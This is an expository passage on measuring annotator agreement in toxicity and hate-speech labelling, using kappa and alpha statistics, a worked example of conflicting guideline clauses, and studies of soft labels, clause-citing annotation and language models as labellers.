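Some agreement is luck. Two people who called 95 per cent of comments "not toxic" without reading them would still agree about 90 per cent of the time. Fleiss' κ, a version of kappa that works for more than two annotators, corrects for this:

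κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ), where *A*ₑ = Σₖ *p*ₖ²

Here *p*ₖ is the share of all annotators' combined labels that are *k*. *A*ₑ is therefore the agreement expected if everyone labelled at random but used each label as often as the group did. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, warns that several coefficients called κ estimate chance agreement differently, so researchers should say which one they used.

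Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. α differs from κ mainly in assigning a distance to each pair of labels. On a graded scale, "toxic" against "very toxic" can count as a smaller disagreement than "not toxic" against "very toxic", whereas κ counts every mismatch equally. α also corrects a slight bias in the estimate of chance, and its general form works when annotators skipped some comments. With only two labels and thousands of judgements, α and Fleiss' κ are practically identical.

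### A thousand comments

Suppose ten annotators label 1,000 comments under the small guideline with clauses A to D. Sixty comments quote a slur to report it, so A and B conflict. Six annotators favour A and label all sixty toxic, while the other four favour B and label none toxic. Another forty comments insult an official while criticising him, so C and D conflict. Three annotators favour C and label all forty toxic, while the other seven favour D and label none toxic. The remaining 900 comments are clear, 200 toxic and 700 not, and each annotator mislabels a random 2 per cent of them. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume they make no such errors on the conflict comments.

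Two annotators differ on a clear comment only if exactly one of them slips, and the chance of that is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.039.

| Kind of comment | Number | Pairwise disagreement | Share of all disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B conflict | 60 | 0.533 | 37% |
| C and D conflict | 40 | 0.467 | 22% |
| Clear | 900 | 0.039 | 41% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.086 | 100% |

Overall, the annotators agree 91.4 per cent of the time. "Toxic" makes up 25.8 per cent of their labels, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.258² + 0.742², or 0.617. κ is therefore (0.914 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617), or about 0.78. Krippendorff's α is the same to four decimal places.

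The 100 conflict comments are only a tenth of the collection but cause about 59 per cent of the disagreement. Without them, κ would be 0.89. A team could still easily be pleased with the overall κ, since it matches the best result in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, which they obtained with their detailed guidelines. Artstein reports that computational linguists generally accept values above 0.8 as reliable, and somewhat lower ones in some circumstances.

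Telling annotators to concentrate harder would address only the smaller part of the problem. Even if they made no more careless mistakes, they would still split six to four and seven to three on the comments where clauses conflict.

### Finding what κ hides

The easiest check is to count the dissenters on each comment. In the example, about 165 clear comments will have at least one dissenter, so a list of every disputed comment would contain more slips than conflicts. But about 150 of those 165 will have only one. If the team keeps only comments with three or more dissenters, it will be left with the 100 conflict comments and perhaps one clear comment. This works less well when nearly all the annotators have the same private precedence. A conflict that splits the group nine to one looks like a slip on any single comment, and the team can recognize it only by noticing that the same person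 dissents every time.

If the team can sort its comments into kinds, it can compare how much annotators disagree on each kind, as in the table. Artstein recommends reporting agreement separately for each homogeneous part of a collection. In an example from his own work, four annotators rated the coherence of a conversational program's replies on a scale from 1 to 5, and α was a respectable 0.786. The program answered directly when it had high confidence in its interpretation of a question, and otherwise changed the subject. For the direct answers α was 0.794, but for the evasions, which made up about half the data, it was 0.097, little better than chance. The overall figure was high because the annotators agreed that evasions were generally less coherent than answers, even though they couldn't agree on which evasions were better.

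For toxicity labels, plain pairwise disagreement is usually a safer measure than κ within a single kind of comment. On the 700 harmless comments in the example, the annotators agree on 96 per cent of pairs, but κ is about zero because almost every label is "not toxic" and random labelling at the same rate would agree about as often. For the A/B comments κ is −0.11, so someone who compared only the two κ values might conclude that the annotators were nearly as confused about the harmless comments as about the quoted slurs.

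When there are more than two labels, sorting disagreements by label pair can help show which categories overlap. If annotators had to choose between "abusive", "hateful", "normal" and "spam", an overlap between the categories for abuse and hate would produce many abusive/hateful splits. A high count doesn't always indicate an overlap, since annotators who slip at random will still confuse two common labels more often than two rare ones. The check is no use with only "toxic" and "not toxic", because every disagreement falls into the same pair.

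### Each annotator's rate

When ten annotators split six to four on a single A/B comment, the team can't tell whether they follow private precedences or are all unsure and choose "toxic" at random about 60 per cent of the time. The team can find out by calculating how often each annotator chose "toxic" across all sixty A/B comments. If they follow private precedences, six annotators will have a rate of 100 per cent and four will have a rate of 0. If they are all choosing at random, nearly all ten rates will fall between about 47 and 73 per cent.

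The same difference appears when annotators are compared in pairs. With private precedences, 24 of the 45 pairs disagree on all sixty comments and the other 21 never disagree. With coin-flipping, every pair disagrees on roughly 29 of the sixty.

An annotator's preference between A and B need not predict her preference between C and D. The ten annotators might divide like this:

| Annotators | "Toxic" on A/B comments | "Toxic" on C/D comments | "Toxic" on clear comments | "Toxic" overall |
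|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 23% | 31% |
| 3 to 6 | 100% | 0% | 23% | 27% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 23% | 25% |
| 8 to 10 | 0% | 0% | 23% | 21% |

Annotators 1 and 2 are as strict as annotators 8 to 10 on clear comments, and the two groups differ only where the guideline allows either answer. A supervisor who saw only the overall rates would probably think that annotators 1 and 2 were strict and 8 to 10 lenient, and might ask them all to move towards the middle.

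Reidsma and Carletta pointed out in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) that a single reliability figure can't separate random slips from patterned disagreement. One check they suggest is to take only the items on which two annotators disagree and test whether one annotator's label predicts the other's, which it shouldn't if the disagreements are random. The test needs at least three labels, because with two, one annotator's label in a disagreement always determines the other's. For toxicity, the team can instead count how often each annotator is the stricter one. Annotators 3 and 8 differ on about 95 comments, and annotator 3 chose "toxic" on about four-fifths of them. If they differed only through slips, each would have been the stricter one about half the time.

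Real rates will be less clear-cut than 0 or 100 per cent, partly because people make mistakes on conflict comments too. An annotator may also have a more specific rule of her own, such as following A unless the writer was the victim of the slur. Her rate might then be 70 per cent even though she is completely consistent. Another annotator may have followed A for a fortnight and B ever since. His overall rate would be close to that of someone choosing at random, but sorting his labels by date would reveal the switch. Asking annotators to relabel some comments is a more direct check of consistency.

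The number of comments matters as well. An annotator who chooses at random, with a 60 per cent chance of picking one label over the other, has about a 9 per cent chance of giving five A/B comments the same label. In a large team, several people would therefore seem to have a firm private precedence by luck. With ten comments, the chance falls below 1 per cent.

### Grouping annotators who read the task alike

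A team can calculate the rates only if it already knows which comments belong to the A/B kind. A team that doesn't suspect a conflict can instead count how many comments each pair of annotators disagreed on. In the example, two annotators with the same private precedences disagree on about 35 comments, all because of slips. The count rises to about 75 if they differ over C and D, 95 if they differ over A and B, and 135 if they differ over both. Clustering the annotators by these counts should recover the four rows of the table. The team could then read the comments that separate one group from another, and would soon notice that they all quoted slurs or insulted officials.

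Kairam and Heer (2016), in *Parting Crowds*, introduced this approach as "crowd-parting". Their crowd workers marked entities (mentions of things such as people and places) in Wikipedia articles and tweets. Kairam and Heer grouped the workers by shared patterns in their answers and found different but valid interpretations. No single group clustered around the experts' labels in either collection, and different groups departed from those labels in different systematic ways. A project that scored its workers against expert answers would have counted all of these departures as mistakes.

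The groups may not have come from conflicting clauses. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) summarise the study as showing that disagreement can depend on how conservatively or liberally workers interpret category definitions. That sounds more like the effect of a vague term than of a clause conflict. The method is still useful for finding conflicts, because it only needs groups of people who consistently answer differently, whatever the reason. Nguyen, Lease and Wallace later built a model that groups workers and combines their labels at the same time. On a similar task, this gave better groups than combining the labels first and grouping workers afterwards, and a small study with human participants suggested that the groups helped them make sense of the labels.

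Clustering works only if annotators have labelled many of the same comments. In the example, every annotator labels every comment, which few projects have the budget for. If a project has hundreds of annotators and sends each comment to three of them, most pairs will share hardly any comments, and almost none from a rare conflict set. Two annotators' individual rates can be compared even if they share no comments, as long as each has labelled enough comments of the same kind and the project assigned those comments at random.

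### Disagreement in real projects

Systematic disagreement is well documented, but published cases traced to a conflict between two clauses are much harder to find. An older study shows how strongly patterned disagreement can be without any clause conflict. In *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014) asked people with linguistics degrees to tag each word in newspaper text, conversation transcripts and Twitter posts with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They collected two sets of tags for 500 sentences or tweets from each source, and deliberately gave no guidance on hard cases.

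The annotators disagreed about much the same things in every source, such as whether "his" in "his car" is a determiner or a pronoun. Plank and colleagues ranked pairs of tags by how often annotators confused them, and the correlations between the sources' rankings ranged from 0.644 to 0.869, where 1 would mean an identical order. Lay annotators on a crowdsourcing site rated their instructions 4.4 out of 5 for clarity but still confused roughly the same pairs as the linguists. Three annotators with doctorates in linguistics then reviewed a sample of the conflicting labels and judged only about 20 per cent of them to be errors.

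These annotators had no clauses for the hard cases, so they can't have been choosing between conflicting ones. They had met a gap, and they filled it in a regular way. Plank and colleagues recommend embracing such disagreements instead of writing guidelines to suppress them. That is reasonable when linguists disagree too (nine members of linguistics faculties, given ten of the hard examples, differed on eight). It is less helpful to a platform that must either remove a comment or leave it up.

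Toxicity annotators also give different labels without always disagreeing. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators classified their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34 to 82 per cent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted the other labels as equally and simultaneously correct, the figure was at least 72 per cent for every question. Overlapping categories would produce splits in which more than one label is correct. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different interpretations of the comment rather than from clause conflicts.

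A sentiment study comes closer to a clause conflict. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three native speakers of Setswana, a language of Botswana and South Africa, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. "Negative" against "neutral" was the most common disagreement throughout, with 1,448 cases, followed by "positive" against "neutral" with 420. The first count is about 3.4 times the second, though Abdulmumin and colleagues call the difference an order of magnitude. Much of the difference reflects how common the labels are. The final dataset has 1,445 negative tweets and 520 positive ones, so labels assigned at random in those proportions would give a ratio of about 2.8.

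The guideline classed factual statements about negative events as neutral and explicitly evaluative language as negative. A tweet that reports a fatal bus crash and calls it a disgrace appears to meet both conditions, and the published summary of the guideline does not rank the two rules. Some of the 1,448 cases could therefore come from a clause conflict. Abdulmumin and colleagues favour another explanation, that Setswana political commentary is often indirect or ironic, which makes it hard to tell whether a tweet is evaluative. Finding out how much each explanation accounts for would require sorting the disputed tweets by kind and checking whether the same annotator kept choosing "negative".

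The study also gives reason to doubt that annotators keep to their private rules for long. Agreement fell from a κ of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. (This is Randolph's κ, which assumes that chance would pick every label equally often. On the thousand comments above, it would give 0.83 instead of 0.78.) Tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute of each other had a κ of 0.98, against 0.65 for those labelled more than a day apart. If everyone had followed a fixed rule, the delay should not have mattered. But in the later batches, delays were longer and two annotators gave longer runs of the same label, so fatigue is hard to separate from timing. People who label the same tweet in the same minute may also be sitting together and talking, even if the software hides their answers.

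The largest of these studies, *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), analysed 4.3 million entries in the moderation logs of 24 subreddits, the topic communities that make up Reddit. It counted a case as disputed if one moderator removed a comment and another approved it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.54 per cent of actions.

Most of these disputes were not between people. In 87 per cent of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human last, usually to restore something the bot had removed. One bot removed a comment whose writer jokingly called himself a "europoor", because the word matched a filter for racist terms. The bot behaves rather like an annotator who always puts the slur ban first, but the resemblance is misleading, since a keyword filter has no exemption to weigh against the ban. Only 7.79 per cent of the sequences began and ended with a human. (Alipour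 and colleagues also say that 53.86 per cent of the disputed actions come from cases with human moderators only, which is hard to reconcile with this. That figure may really be the share of actions that humans took.)

Even the disputes between humans are weak evidence of clause conflict. A moderator who reverses a decision can normally see the original one, so the two judgements are not independent, as annotators' labels should be. The reversing moderator had served on average 51 days longer than the first, which fits the correction of beginners' mistakes at least as well as it fits disagreement over which rule takes precedence. Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had an interpretable reason attached, and some of those reasons were only a high number of user reports, which does not show which community rule the moderator applied.

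## What a classifier learns when the conflict stays in the data

Suppose the team with the thousand comments trains a classifier without looking for conflicts. If it reduces the ten labels for each comment to one by majority vote, every A/B comment comes out toxic, by six votes to four, and every C/D comment comes out not toxic, by seven to three. A model that fits these labels will learn that the ban on slurs overrides the exemption for quoted abuse, and that the exemption for criticising officials overrides the ban on insults, though nobody on the team decided either point. If two of the six annotators who favour A had favoured B, the model would have learned the opposite rule about quoted slurs.

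As with Perspective, a test on labels from the same annotators won't reveal this. If the guideline's author wanted B to prevail, the model is wrong about all sixty A/B comments. Those are 6 per cent of the thousand comments, but 23 per cent of the 260 that the model labels toxic.

### Three votes per comment

Now suppose the team draws three of its ten annotators at random for each comment and takes their majority vote. There are 120 possible trios. For an A/B comment, 20 trios consist entirely of annotators who favour A, and another 60 include two who do, so 80 of the 120 produce the label "toxic". For a C/D comment, 98 of the 120 produce "not toxic".

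| Kind of comment | Number | Majority of ten | Majority of three | Labels that differ from the majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B conflict | 60 | All toxic | 67% toxic | 20 |
| C and D conflict | 40 | All not toxic | 82% not toxic | 7 |
| Clear | 900 | All correct | 99.9% correct | 1 |

If two neighbours both complain about the slur on the bus shelter, their comments have a 44 per cent chance of getting opposite labels. Nothing in the text predicts which comment gets which label, because that depends on which annotator reads it. About 27 of the thousand labels are unpredictable for this reason.

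The most accurate classifier possible would give each kind of comment its more common label, matching 97.2 per cent of the labels. Like κ, this average hides the conflicts. The classifier would match 99.9 per cent of the labels on clear comments but only 73 per cent on conflict comments.

This ideal classifier would still treat A as overriding B, since two-thirds of the labels fit that rule. A real model trained on only sixty such comments might instead learn a rule that no annotator follows, such as excusing quoted slurs in comments that mention a school. Twenty of the sixty are labelled "not toxic" for no reason that appears in the text, and training will link that label to any word that happens to be more common in those twenty.

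The draw can also affect comparisons between models. *STABLEVAL* (2026) considers test items whose majority label depends on a single vote. Removing annotators at random will sometimes flip such a label, and the flip can reverse the ranking of two systems with close scores.

Some teams avoid the problem by discarding the comments that annotators disputed. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that such comments will still turn up once the model is in use. In the example, the team would lose all 100 conflict comments and keep a very clean training set. But every slur left in it would be in a toxic comment, so the model would probably follow A by default and call quoted slurs toxic too.

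### What soft labels keep

A team can train the model on the share of annotators who gave each answer, as Perspective's developers do, instead of choosing a single answer. Researchers call these shares soft labels. In the example, A/B comments get 0.6 and C/D comments get 0.3, and an ideal model would return exactly those scores.

Soft labels also preserve averages better than majority votes do when only three people label each comment. A single comment's soft label can then only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, but the average over many A/B comments is still 0.6. A majority vote of three raises that average to 0.67 and lowers the average for C/D comments from 0.3 to 0.18.

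However, a soft label records the split without its cause. If the team later adds a rule that B prevails, it has to read the comments to find the ones to relabel, because it can't find them by searching for 0.6.

The cut-off also matters, because an ideal model classifies every quoted slur as toxic at 0.5 and as acceptable at 0.7. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore also chooses between A and B, probably while thinking about something else, such as how many comments the moderators can review in a day.

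Real models recover the split only roughly. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that soft labels had more effect on where predictions matched the annotators than on how closely they matched overall. Models trained on soft labels ranked contested comments slightly above unanimous ones. But on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than a simple word-frequency baseline. Asking large language models to predict the vote count did not close the gap.

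### Three ways to train on disputed posts

Researchers have measured how disagreement affects real classifiers, but they have not separated clause conflicts from other causes of disagreement. One such test used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that 42.6 per cent of annotator disagreement in HateXplain is over whether a post is hate speech or offensive language.

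The figure counts only the 405 of 950 disputed posts in the test set for which annotators used just the labels "hate speech" and "offensive". The significance test printed beside it instead compares how often annotators disputed offensive posts (67.9 per cent) and normal ones (35.5 per cent). The concentration of disputes at the boundary between hate speech and offensive still looks real. If annotators had picked labels at random in roughly the proportions of the three classes, at most about 24 per cent of the disputed posts would have fallen there.

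Muhumuza and colleagues then trained BERT, a fairly small language model from 2018, in three ways. One version learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to label a new post.

| Training | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, all posts | Confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary |
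|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 69.1% | 0.710 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 69.1% | 0.648 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 68.8% | 0.495 |

The overall accuracy hides a gap of 22 to 28 percentage points, and neither alternative to majority labels narrowed it. The models' errors explain only part of this gap, because the "correct" answer for a disputed post is the majority vote of three people who split two to one, and a different three might have split the other way. On the A/B comments, even the best possible classifier would match such a majority only 67 per cent of the time. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the label "was never reliable on these inputs".

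For the same reason, accuracy is a poor test of soft labels, which are meant to reproduce the split among annotators rather than the most common label. Soft labels did lower the model's confidence when it was wrong. The version with separate outputs had even lower confidence in these cases, but averaging the outputs merges the annotators' views again, as the paper acknowledges.

Muhumuza and colleagues think the annotators drew the line between offensive and hateful in different places. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. In 58.2 per cent of the pairs where one person chose offensive and the other hateful, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. This overlap makes careless reading a less likely explanation, although three annotators per post are too few to rule it out. The overlap is also consistent with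 a clause conflict, since two people who rank A and B differently might both highlight the slur.

The distinction affects the remedy. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the categories with a scale of harm, such as 1 to 5. That could help if annotators differ slightly over severity. But for the complaint about the bus shelter, an annotator who follows A might choose 5 and one who follows B might choose 1.

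### How a toxicity score fell to 0.73

Gordon and colleagues made the best-known attempt to correct test scores for disagreement. They used ROC AUC, which measures how reliably a model scores toxic comments above non-toxic ones (guessing gives 0.5). Toxicity models were scoring about 0.95 on tests that compared them with one combined label per comment, which made the problem look nearly solved. Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how well a model's decisions would match the judgments of individual annotators.

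They used a Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million comments with 4 to 10 annotators each. To avoid blaming the model for annotators' slips, they first estimated how often people departed from their own usual answer. The collection included about 100,000 labels from people who had seen the same comment more than once. If an annotator departs from her usual answer with probability *p*, she will contradict herself on a repeat with probability

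*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

For comments where 55 to 60 per cent of the labels agreed, *r* was 0.291, which gives a slip rate *p* of about 0.18. Correcting for slips at that rate changes a 60–40 split to about 65–35. Gordon and colleagues made this correction across the collection, drew new individual labels from the adjusted shares, and tested predictions against them.

An imaginary classifier, an "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer, scored a perfect 1 on an ordinary test but 0.734 on the adjusted one. A real model, built from a popular entry in Jigsaw's public competition, fell from 0.973 to 0.726. That model is old now, but the oracle's score depends only on the labels, so a newer model would not raise it. The adjustment makes little difference where people agree. When the task was to decide which meaning a word has in a sentence, the oracle's accuracy was still 99.7 per cent.

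The value of 0.734 depends on how slips are estimated. When Gordon and colleagues used a different method, the oracle scored 0.806. The oracle also gives only yes-or-no answers, while ROC AUC rewards finer ranking, so a model that returned the vote shares could beat it. On the thousand comments, with slips removed, the yes-or-no oracle would score 0.96 and a model that returned the shares would score 0.995. The 0.73 is therefore better understood as a limit for models that give yes-or-no answers than for models that give graded scores.

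The method also can't detect a clause conflict. An annotator who always puts clause A before clause B will give the same answer when she sees the comment again, so the method counts her ranking of the clauses as a settled opinion about toxicity. Gordon and colleagues regard much of the disagreement as irreducible. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) adds that more precise definitions may not help, because annotators suppress their real views to give the "right" answer. That would be a loss in descriptive labelling, but in prescriptive labelling annotators are supposed to set their own views aside.

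### Equally accurate models that contradict each other

A model's decision about a particular comment can also depend on random choices made during training. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) retrained two public toxicity models many times, changing only the random seed, which affects the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the versions that were statistically as accurate as the original, which left 35 of 40 for one model and 18 of 20 for the other.

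They ran these versions on text from four collections. At least two of the 35 versions contradicted each other on 34.2 per cent of the texts, and at least two of the 18 did so on 23.9 per cent. Gomez and colleagues compare this to judges who decide cases by flipping coins, which is a little unfair because one version that differs from the rest is enough to count a text as contradictory. Two versions picked at random disagree on only 8.4 per cent of texts in the larger group and 6.9 per cent in the smaller. Where the 35 versions conflicted, typically about one in seven disagreed with the rest, whereas coin flips would tend to split them evenly.

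Much of the text was also unlike anything the models had trained on. The original model in the larger group was right only 58 per cent of the time on one collection. Its retrained versions averaged 85 per cent accuracy on unseen text from the collection it had trained on, but 28.6 per cent of those texts were still contradictory.

The versions contradicted each other more often on texts that had divided the human annotators, even though they were trained only on majority labels. A clause conflict could contribute to this. If similar comments have opposite labels, the model's score for them may be close to the cut-off, where a small change can flip the predicted label. But the versions also contradicted each other on texts that the annotators had labelled unanimously, so disputed labels can't be the whole explanation.

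Gomez and colleagues recommend an existing remedy, taking a majority vote among equally accurate models. This should make the output steadier, but it wouldn't settle a conflict between clauses. If most labels favour A, the combined models will favour A more reliably.

### Models that read the guideline

Annotators' disagreements also affect tests of model labellers. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, gave the human annotators' guidelines to six models from two families, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 VL, which can process video as well as text. The models labelled 300 posts that TikTok had removed, from a collection about the 2024 state election in Saxony. Each model labelled every post five times, answering five questions each time.

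Ruiz and colleagues sorted the questions, rather than the posts, by how well the human annotators had agreed. Krippendorff's α was 0.81 for whether a post was political and 0.74 for whether it concerned Saxony, but only 0.48 for whether it was intolerant, and 0.55 and 0.38 for two questions about entertainment. For the three questions with lower agreement, they compared the share of a model's five runs that gave "yes" with the share of annotators who did, instead of looking for a correct answer. They measured the difference with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the two shares.

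On the intolerance question, the middle-sized models had lower, and therefore better, Brier scores than the largest ones. The middle-sized Gemma scored 0.17 and the largest 0.31, while the middle-sized Qwen scored 0.12 and the largest 0.20. The paper concludes that medium-sized models often capture human disagreement better. However, the largest Qwen did best in its family on both entertainment questions, so the evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from Gemma and the intolerance question. Newer models may behave differently.

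Ruiz and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them more confident, so their answers vary little from run to run even where people disagree. They did not compare the models with versions without this training. If they are right, running a model five times on a quoted slur might reveal no more of the conflict than running it once.

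## Recording which clause each annotator applied

From the labels, a team can tell which comments split its annotators and which annotators take the same side, but not which clauses they applied. In the running example, the team had to find the clauses by reading the disputed comments, which is manageable with four clauses but much harder with a hundred, or when several apply at once. Suppose a man writes that "our spineless mayor" shouted a slur at his neighbour, and spells out the slur. All four clauses apply. An annotator who chooses "toxic" may be thinking of the slur or of "spineless", and one who chooses "not toxic" may be thinking of the exemption for quotation or the one for criticising officials. The labels would be the same whichever pair of clauses caused the split.

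The obvious remedy is to ask annotators which clause they applied.

### A paragraph for every antisemitic tweet

Jikeli, Karali and colleagues (2023), in *Antisemitic Messages?*, recorded which clause annotators applied when labelling a collection of 6,941 tweets. They used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism, which they divided into 12 paragraphs. Two of their eight trained annotators labelled each tweet. An annotator who called a tweet antisemitic had to choose the paragraph that applied before moving on to the next tweet.

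Annotators could also tick a box if they personally disagreed with the definition's answer for a tweet. This let them record their own opinion, so they had less reason to let it affect the label. If an annotator felt that a tweet was antisemitic but no paragraph covered it, she had to label it "not antisemitic" and tick the box. Those ticks therefore also help identify possible gaps in the definition.

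The form is poorly suited to finding clause conflicts because it has annotators cite a paragraph only when they answer "antisemitic". If the team in the running example used such a form, the six annotators who favour A would record A for a quoted slur, and the other four would record nothing. The team would learn that annotators disagree about A, but not that B is the reason.

Jikeli and colleagues partly made up for this with a separate flag for tweets that report or condemn antisemitism, which is roughly what clause B covers. They needed the flag because only 34 per cent of the tweets they collected for containing one anti-Jewish slur were antisemitic, and many of the others objected to the word. Before publication they looked for tweets with both labels and corrected nine, but annotators had used the flag inconsistently, especially early on.

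Before discussion, the annotators' κ was 0.66. The reasons they gave for disagreeing included fatigue, missing context and overlooked details. In an earlier project that used the same definition, Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling (2019) found that differing interpretations of it were relatively rare (*Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism*). But the annotators had already discussed such differences in trial studies, and the team had clarified the guideline in response. Differing interpretations would probably be more common with a new guideline.

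### Clauses first, labels afterwards

Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) object in *Let Guidelines Guide You* that when a form asks for both a label and a clause, an annotator can decide on the label first and then look for a clause to justify it. They propose a "guideline-centred" method in which annotators report only clauses and never see the labels.

In ordinary prescriptive labelling, a project has a set of items *X*, a set of classes *C* (the possible labels) and a set of guideline clauses *G*. The annotator reads the clauses, works out which class or classes fit item *x*, and reports only those. Ruggeri and colleagues split this into two steps:

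*h*: *x* → *G*ₓ, the clauses that the annotator thinks apply to *x*

*r*: *g* → *c*, the class that belongs to clause *g*

The annotator performs the first step. The team writes a fixed table in advance, so a program can perform the second by looking up the class of every clause she reported. This gives *L(x)*, the set of labels for the comment as she reads it.

For the small guideline, the table would map A and C to "toxic" and B and D to "not toxic". The team would remove these labels from the clauses before showing them to anyone, so A would become "contains a slur" and B would become "quotes abuse to report or condemn it". The team would also have to offer a "no clause applies" option for comments such as "lovely photo".

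The comment from the woman who spelled out the slur on the bus shelter fits both A and B, so an annotator who reads it carefully reports both. The table handles each clause separately, so it returns both "toxic" and "not toxic" and has no rule for deciding between them. The team has then found a clause conflict from one careful annotator's report, without any disagreement between annotators.

Annotators can still take the shortcut when the labels are hidden. Most people can guess what happens to a comment that "contains a slur", and an annotator who wants it removed could leave B unticked. But she would have to ignore something plainly true of the comment.

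The method also reduces the work that some revisions require. If the team later decides that B prevails over A, it can change the table and recompute the label of every comment for which annotators reported both, without anyone rereading the comments. But if the team rewrites a clause's condition, annotators have to judge again whether it holds.

### Counting the clauses on each side

A team may also want to know how much disagreement each conflict causes, and for that it needs to know which clause decided each annotator's label. Suppose all ten annotators give a label for each comment and cite one deciding clause. For any two clauses *g* and *h* with different labels, the number of disagreeing pairs in which one annotator cites *g* and the other cites *h* is

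*N*(*g*, *h*) = Σᵢ *n*ᵢ(*g*) × *n*ᵢ(*h*)

where *n*ᵢ(*g*) is the number of annotators who cite *g* for comment *i*. On each A/B comment, six annotators cite A and four cite B, which makes 24 pairs. Sixty such comments make 1,440. Each C/D comment adds 3 × 7, or 21, and forty of them make 840.

| Clauses cited | Comments in dispute | Disagreeing pairs | Pairs per disputed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
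| A against B | 60 | 1,440 | 24 |
| C against D | 40 | 840 | 21 |
| Various, from slips | about 165 | about 1,590 | about 10 |

The slips produce the most pairs, but these are spread over several combinations, perhaps unevenly. Most slips happen on harmless comments, where everyone else reports that no clause applies, so "A against no clause" and "C against no clause" could each collect several hundred pairs. The last column helps here, because a lone dissenter among ten annotators makes only nine pairs.

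Citing only the deciding clause works less well when few people label each comment. With three annotators, 24 of the 120 possible trios all favour A or all favour B on an A/B comment. The annotators would therefore agree on about 12 of the 60 comments, and nobody would have recorded the other clause. On the safest form, annotators would first list every clause that applies and then mark the one that decided the label.

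### What it costs and what people report

Recording clauses is slow. When Ruggeri and colleagues tested their method with human annotators, a batch took 150 minutes, compared with 60 for ordinary labelling. A team could save time by collecting plain labels first and asking for clauses only where at least three of its ten annotators dissented, which in the example means about 100 comments instead of 1,000. But the annotators would then be explaining labels they had already given, which the method was meant to prevent.

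The annotators in the test reported different clauses in 115 cases. In 66 of these, the clauses led to the same label, so ordinary labelling would have shown only the other 49 as disagreements. Many of the 66 may be harmless, as when one annotator files a slur aimed at a person under clause A and another files it under clause C. Others may be early signs of future disagreement, since two people who apply different clauses to one comment may label the next one differently.

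The annotators then discussed their choices. They settled 72 cases by adopting one annotator's clauses and 15 by combining both sets. In another 25, more than a fifth of the total, they agreed on clauses that differed from what either had reported. A single recorded clause is therefore weak evidence, and a team should look for pairs of clauses that recur over many comments.

A classifier can also reach the right label by applying the wrong clause. Ruggeri and colleagues trained models on about 20,000 social media comments, which annotators had sorted under 11 clauses about sexism. Their best model that used the clauses recognised 788 of the 970 sexist comments in the test set, slightly more than the 771 that an ordinary classifier found. But it chose the same clause as the annotators for only 365 of those 788, which a test of the labels alone would not have shown.

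Small language models did much worse when asked for clauses instead of labels. On the same collection, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had an F₁ score of 68 out of 100 when it gave labels directly, and 39 when it named clauses that a program then converted to labels. F₁ combines missed items and false alarms into one measure. The model dates from 2024, and much larger ones now exist.

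### Two models and 177 rules

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues asked newer models to cite the rules behind their decisions. Their dataset, ModerationBench, contains 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, split equally between random posts, posts from reputable organisations, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had given a warning label, and unlabelled posts that resembled the labelled ones. The models received a policy of 177 rules: 11 label definitions, 88 rules from Bluesky's community guidelines, and 78 details about what each label covers and exempts. For each post, they had to choose one label, such as "rude", "threat" or "porn", or decide that it needed none.

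The citation test used only the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, where the models agreed least. Even on these posts, the open-weight models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 chose the same label about four times in five. After each decision, the researchers asked the model to explain it briefly and quote the rules that supported it. They counted how often each model cited each rule and compared the counts in two ways.

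Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares the order of the rules. Each model's rules are ranked from most to least cited, and if there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ₖ² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d*ₖ is the difference between rule *k*'s two ranks and *n* is the number of rules. A value of 1 means that the orders are identical, and 0 means that one order gives no help in predicting the other.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the shares instead. If *p*ₖ and *q*ₖ are the shares of the two models' citations that go to rule *k*, and *m*ₖ is the average of the two, then

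JSD = ½ Σ *p*ₖ log₂(*p*ₖ/*m*ₖ) + ½ Σ *q*ₖ log₂(*q*ₖ/*m*ₖ)

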